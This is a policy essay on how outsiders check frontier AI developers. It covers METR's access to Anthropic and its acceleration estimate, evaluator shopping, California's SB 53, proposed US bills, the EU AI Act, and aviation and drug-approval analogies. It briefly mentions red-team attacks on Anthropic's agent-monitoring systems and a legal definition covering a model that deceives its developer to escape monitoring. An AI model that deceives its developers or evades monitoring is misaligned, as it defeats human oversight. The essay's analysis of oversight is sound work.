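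Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. If major releases are 110 days apart, a company could release three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest extra reviews after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, including a limited review that takes six to eight weeks. Even that is too slow for a release two weeks away, so auditors are better at checking whether a company's warnings generally reach the board than at delivering any particular warning.

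The main weakness of auditors who report only to a company's board is that they have nobody else to tell if the board always sides with the chief executive. Their work then changes nothing, even if they do it properly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that they manage serious risks adequately, but it lets each company choose who.

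### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators can tell the public what they find, but they normally depend on the developer for access. Anthropic has given METR more access over time. When METR reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk in 2025, it worked mostly from the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, as Gomez and colleagues describe, and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. By March 2026, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

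In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

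METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and free tokens (units of model use that developers normally sell). METR therefore depends on developers more for access than for money. A company that disliked a report could answer METR's next request more slowly or invite another evaluator instead.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an undated post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its reviews have since become much more thorough, but METR still has no power to delay a release.

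### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's examination of Anthropic, the most thorough outside examination of a frontier developer so far, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment from the company. METR lists what it saw in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes data on several stages of training, the computing power each used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

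Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included every developer's models, the estimate was 1.4.

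METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because someone who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run them.

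Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in an Associated Press report quoted by Brinsa, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

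METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so Anthropic could not withhold evidence secretly. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It was also free to state its main conclusions about risk, though it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

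Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She read only the public version, which seemed to her to show that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

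In a filing for the sale of its shares, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not because of anything observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

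It is hard to say how much METR's work influenced the announcement. Anthropic gave its first warning before METR published its report, but it had the right to redact the report and so must have read it before the public did. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and American law lets investors sue a company that misleads them in the filing for such a sale. The risk of a lawsuit may have influenced the announcement as much as any evaluator did.

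### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice in 2026, which is some evidence that it is not lenient. But a developer that wanted a more lenient evaluator could look for one. Suppose five evaluators each independently have a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe model. If the developer can consult all five in private and publish only a favourable review, it has a 67% chance of getting one, the same as if a panel of five could release a model on a single approval. The developer can also get a favourable review from a single evaluator by asking a narrow question, allowing too little time or withholding the model that matters.

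Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its June proposals for legislation, and lists several remedies:

- With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, or the government pays, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging.
- Under random assignment, an agency rates evaluators and draws one of the better ones by lot for each developer, at least when the stakes are high.
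- Licensing would keep out evaluators who lack the necessary skill or independence.
- A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from going straight to a job at a company they had just reviewed.

Good evidence supports combining the first two, though it doesn't come from AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

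The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Repeat measurements would also be harder for AI, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model's research ability is dangerous, while a second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney. Still, assigning evaluators at random would remove the simplest way for developers to shop for a lenient one, and developers could adopt this now without a law. They could also announce each evaluation before it begins, as drug companies register clinical trials, so that they could not quietly drop an unfavourable one.

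Licensing evaluators is riskier. Few evaluators are competent, and a strict licence could leave a handful of established ones with no competition. The officials who grant licences would also gain power over who may criticise a developer. Long cooling-off periods could also reduce the number of evaluators, because people who know how to test a frontier model may not want a job that rules out so many others.

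### What state law makes developers disclose

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to give outsiders some information. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model that includes a summary of its catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

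*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the grounds for them, and gives public bodies the job of checking. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

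In practice the law relies more on trust than on verification. It does not require an independent audit, and a company can comply with a vague framework more easily than with a precise one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with these duties. Singer and colleagues think important choices remain, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

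The legal definition of an incident is one obstacle to that. It covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fit none of these descriptions, even though it is the kind of near miss that aviation regulators learn from.

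SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A prosecutor would have struggled to challenge the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August report, because the company's central estimate was below two. More importantly, a prosecutor who read only the public report would have had no reason to question it. The discrepancy came out because METR had read both versions of the report.

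Officials could ask better questions if they had more staff who understood frontier models. Such people often change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. A state that banned all such moves would struggle to hire anyone, but it could keep new officials off cases involving a recent employer.

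### Whistleblowers

Employees may notice things that no evaluator thinks to ask about. The public learned of Microsoft's unapproved tests in India because Daniel Kokotajlo talked to a newspaper. Kokotajlo had refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed these terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise.

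Going to the board can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security and later cited the memo as one reason for firing him. OpenAI denies that raising the concern led to his dismissal. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who heard his account would have been more hesitant to write to a director.

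SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with authority to address the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter. This gives a worried tester a legal way to reach the board without going through their manager, but a quarterly update could come too late if a launch is only weeks away.

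SB 53's protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and engineers who happen to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Anthropic's June proposals would extend protection to contractors and forbid contracts that limit people's freedom to report to the authorities.

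A whistleblower may also be wrong, since most employees see only part of the evidence. The law should protect employees who make honest mistakes, and whoever receives a report should check it before stopping anything. A reporting channel can do some good even if nobody uses it, because a manager tempted to soften a test result has to consider that the tester can write to the attorney general.

### Secrecy, publication and confidential access

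Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some evidence secret. A detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help criminals, and each organisation that holds secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses.

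Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to judge. Publishing a detail that helped every developer build stronger models sooner could make everyone less safe, but it would also cost Anthropic money, and an outsider cannot tell which reason weighed more. One test is whether the company would show the evidence to someone who does not compete with it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Worries about competitors would be a weak reason to resist that, although Anthropic could still fear leaks. The US government also keeps its own framework for reviewing models secret.

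In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra gives three reasons to publish such evidence. First, developers learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, because sharing it privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies have less to gain from moving fast and might balance speed and safety differently, but they cannot contribute without knowing the facts. Third, publication lets outsiders check evaluators' work. They would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but not that it had made the right call on every difficult scientific question.

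Anthropic suggests that agencies could counter evaluator shopping by rating evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, but an agency cannot do this well if the developer has removed most of the evidence behind that reasoning. Anthropic also proposes that someone who reads the public version of a risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. This is a sensible standard, and the public evidence on acceleration did not meet it. Readers could estimate acceleration at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions, and even the METR staff who had seen the unpublished evidence did not all agree.

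METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risk justified on balance. Whenever a developer redacts a report, an evaluator should say whether the redactions are justified, as Anthropic's proposals would require. Developers could also publish most redacted material after a fixed delay. A training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year, but outside scientists could still use it to check whether the evaluator had judged correctly.

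A director or regulator deciding about one release can rely on confidential access instead of publication if they can read the full evidence and question the evaluator. Publication is still necessary for scientists who want to test the conclusions, other developers who could adopt a better safeguard, and citizens deciding how much risk they will accept.

For an evaluation to help a decision, the evaluator must also be allowed to share what it learns with the people who decide. A developer should therefore agree that its evaluators can send their full findings, unedited by management, directly to the board committee or outside body that can stop a release. They should agree on this before the work begins, because a company that dislikes the findings will have little reason to let more people read them.

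## Laws that let a government stop a release

An evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous can warn the company's directors, but if the directors want to release it anyway, usually only a government or a court can stop them. Officials have long had that power over aircraft and medicines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had it over AI models too, and in the United States companies and members of Congress have proposed several ways to create a similar power.

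The designs differ in which models they cover, who assesses those models, who may block a release, what happens if the assessor runs out of time, and who hears an appeal. The table compares four of them: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June; a framework Anthropic published the same month; the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives; and the European Union's AI Act.

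| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The most capable, by a test still to be written | Those trained with over 10²⁵ operations, if the developer is large | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties from about 10²⁵ operations |
| Who assesses them? | A federal testing centre | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer and, for the largest companies, a licensed private verifier | The developer, though the Commission can run its own tests |
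| Who may block? | Nobody | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commission |
| What if time runs out? | The developer may release | No set period, but a missing evaluation is a ground for blocking | No waiting period | No waiting period |
| Who hears an appeal? | There is no refusal to appeal | A court, quickly | The Secretary, then a federal court | The EU's courts |

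OpenAI's design makes a company wait for an assessment before it releases a model, but nobody can refuse the release. Officials can refuse one under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Act, but the refusal may come too late because neither law makes the company wait, especially if the company publishes the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on each new model before or when it deploys the model, so the developer could post the report and the weights at the same time, before any official could object.

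### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI would assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of people or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

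OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, but its blueprint leaves each release decision to the company. A public warning from CAISI would still have some effect, because OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits, and people harmed by a model could show a court that its developer had ignored the warning.

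The deadline rule lets a company release its model if the review is late, so the government could quietly end the reviews by leaving CAISI short of staff. If a late review blocked the release instead, the government could ban new models by understaffing CAISI. A sensible compromise would allow only releases that the company can undo, so after a missed deadline it could sell access to the model but not publish the weights.

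A more immediate difficulty, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, is that OpenAI's most important requirements, including evaluations and audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Unless Congress first paid to develop those methods, developers would be waiting for results from which officials could learn very little.

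Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers a set of options. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be some way to block or deter the release of a dangerous model. An agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
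- The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. For example, the agency might have to sue the developer and persuade a judge, though in emergencies it could impose a temporary block that would lapse unless the court upheld it. It might also not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk.

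Most judges could decide whether a report is missing or an evaluator had enough time, even if they knew little about AI. The last ground is harder to use, because it makes the agency depend on someone else's finding. This protects developers from officials who invent a danger. But if evaluators follow the proper procedure and still miss one unsafe model in five, the agency can do nothing about that model, even if its own staff have correctly spotted the danger.

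### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The threshold was 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, and in effect only the Commerce Department could stop a model.

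Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It was also narrower than Anthropic's June proposal, under which a missing or rushed evaluation could have been enough to hold up a release. The word "imminent" narrows the bill considerably. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic from 1% to 3%. Most people would want somebody to be able to stop its release, but a government lawyer would struggle to prove that an epidemic was imminent.

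The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June Anthropic had opposed such overrides unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its own framework. In October it told critics that it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough".

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill places more duties on larger companies. Any developer of a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on the model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending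 must hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and let the verifier see unredacted records at any time.

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts at most 45 days. Unless there is no time, the Secretary must first let the company respond and correct the problem. A final order needs a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

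The company has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must then rule within 30 days. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also chooses who conducts the hearing. Until the order becomes final, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at its reasons. After that, a federal court in Washington could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, which is harder to prove than that the Secretary was probably wrong.

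Anthropic's October bill would require a judge to act before the government could stop a release, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first. The Act's approach is better for decisions the company cannot undo, such as publishing weights, because a court that needed even a week to read the evidence would be too late. It also gives an official more room for abuse. An order would be hard to ignore, since a company that defied one for 45 days could owe $450 million, at up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

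The Act's definitions are less satisfactory because they leave unclear when a risk is imminent. The Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and it calls a risk imminent if it is "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that a model with dangerous abilities creates a present risk from the day it is finished, even if nobody is likely to misuse it for years. A company would reply that the harm itself must be close. The power would cover many ordinary releases under the Secretary's reading, but only emergencies under the company's.

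Officials could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today may need far fewer in a few years. Anthropic's threshold is a tenth as high, and the company expects that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

In return, the Act would stop states from imposing similar new duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets of the Act. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate to set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and to make government, rather than AI companies, responsible for safety standards.

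### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Several would give officials some control over releases, though often less than their sponsors suggest in speeches.

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework (available from Sen. Blumenthal's office) for licensing developers of sophisticated AI models. Developers would have had to register with an independent body and maintain testing and risk management as a condition of their licence. The senators' later U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require less. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took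 part and provided the information the department requested. The department could fine a company at least $1 million a day for not taking part, but could not block a model's release because of poor test results.

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in July. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency their model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would then offer guidance, which developers would not have to follow. A developer that released a model without giving the agency access would have a week to withdraw the model and provide that access. After that, it would face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

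Warner's later bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. That is about two-fifths of the usual 110-day gap between major models, although a company could finish its own tests during the wait. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported that Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass the bill on 24 September. The attempt failed on the floor. Immediate passage normally requires every senator's consent, so one objection can block it.

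Two other bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and creating a new government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

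The bill with the most powerful backers was never published. Senate majority leader John Thune negotiated it with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the senators disagreed about who should test the models. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were doing so. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

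None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and as of early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed no further action. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 with two cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill a year later. Warner's July bill also went to the Commerce Committee. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

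### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The Act has imposed duties on developers of these models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

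As a share of revenue, a fine of 3% is at least fifteen times the most that California can seek for a single violation of SB 53. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, it would be €600 million. The size matters because the Commission cannot physically switch a model off, so it relies on the developer wanting to avoid the fine and to keep selling to about 450 million Europeans.

The Commission should also hear about most large models early. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the developer can know this long before training ends. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger. But the developer does not need permission to release the model, so people would already be using it while the Commission gathered evidence, gave the company a chance to respond and reached a decision. Companies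 can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The Commission's decision stays in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends it.

How well this works in practice is still unknown. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

People who want governments to approve AI systems before release often point to aviation, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, but two of the planes crashed within about two years, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

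In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Important FAA staff did not know about the change. Boeing employees also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in 2021 the company admitted that two of them had deceived the agency.

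The FAA had full power to block a plane but did not know what it was approving. It lacks the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it lets selected Boeing employees do much of the assessment on its behalf. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that some of these employees knew of problems with MCAS and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did this work reported perceiving undue pressure.

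The FAA made a second mistake after the first crash, in October 2018. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software, even though its own analysis estimated that, without a fix, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The second crash came less than five months later, and the FAA grounded the plane only after China and the European Union had. Leaving an approved aircraft in service was easier than approving one with the same known fault would have been.

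This is a warning for AI laws that would depend on company tests, but it does not show that delegation always fails. In the decade before 2017, the FAA also relied heavily on manufacturers' employees, and almost nobody died in crashes of American airliners. The safety of delegation depends on whom the assessors work for and whether somebody repeats part of their work. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be safer than Boeing's employees in this respect, because they would belong to separate organisations and could lose their licences for missing a danger. But the developer would choose and pay them, and the Act would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. CAISI could catch careless verifiers by repeating a sample of their tests, without having to test every model.

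Aviation is also an imperfect comparison because nobody can yet write a precise rule about how likely an AI model is to help a terrorist. The FAA can write a precise rule about a sensor because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail.

### Drug approval and the cost of delay

Drug regulation offers better evidence about the two errors, because economists have tried to count the deaths from each. In September 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at that time, the company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a rule much like the one OpenAI proposes for late evaluations. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, thought the evidence of safety was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late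 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children around the world but fewer than twenty in the United States, where most were harmed through samples given out by doctors.

In 1962, Congress changed the default so that companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required them to prove that their drugs worked. Approval became slower, and critics began to estimate how many patients died waiting. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths per decade, while the FDA's extra caution compared with other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. On these figures, at least twice as many people died because of delays as were saved by the extra caution. The estimate is based on a few important drugs that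 reached Europe first, and its publisher, the Cato Institute, favours less regulation. The FDA now often approves new drugs before European regulators do.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to review deadlines in return. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost because of drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems to have done much more good than harm. But the deadlines may also have led to hasty decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the study's data.

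These studies suggest that a single standard of proof will be too strict for some products and too lax for others. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept, given how each disease harms patients. The customary limit is 2.5%. They put the best limit at 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and at less than 2% for prostate cancer. An AI regulator could likewise accept weaker evidence for a model that helps defend hospitals' computers if only the people who run those computers received it, and demand stronger evidence before anyone published the model's weights.

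The comparison with drugs has limits that make refusal easier to justify for AI. A drug mostly harms people who chose to take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it. The FDA can also measure a drug's benefits and dangers before approval through trials in which some patients receive the drug and others do not. Researchers cannot compare similar worlds with and without a model's release, so nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths a particular refusal would prevent or cause.

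### The Public Citizen lawsuit

People who want to stop a company can sue without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer group that signed ARI's September letter to the Senate, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

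The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation could qualify by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The plaintiffs must then show that building these models is unfair in the legal sense. Executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but weaker evidence that any particular model is too dangerous to build. California judges may also decline a case that would require them to settle a complicated policy question, and whether five companies should stop developing AI is surely such a question.

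A court therefore seems unlikely to order such a broad halt, but if the suit gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Judges also have fewer ties to the industry than most evaluators or officials do. A suit against one release, based on a specific false statement or a missing report, would have a better chance, and a judge can order a temporary stop within days. But the plaintiffs would need to know about the release beforehand, and the order would bind only the companies they had sued.

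In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles for laws and executive action against catastrophic risks, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). On 4 December, Democrats were still working on how to prevent AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

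### Objections to a power to block

Some critics object that the power would cost too much. The smallest company that would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI, so even a $5 million audit would add only 1.5% to its spending. Delays would hurt both the company and its customers more than the paperwork would. Lawmakers can limit delays by covering few models and exempting minor updates, as OpenAI suggests, and by funding enough reviewers, which the drug studies suggest is worth the money.

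Another objection is that regulation protects established companies from newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic both helped write the proposals, and either could comply more easily than a young rival. Size thresholds partly address this, because most start-ups would have few or no duties. They help less if a new company is just large enough to be covered, especially if the few licensed verifiers are busy with bigger customers. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal auditor to report each year on barriers to entry for new verifiers. Congress could do more by paying for a new developer's first evaluation.

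The most serious objection is that officials do not understand frontier models well enough to judge them. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, mainly studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and METR's staff still disagreed about parts of the answer. A government team with 21 or 45 days would struggle to assess every danger a model poses with confidence.

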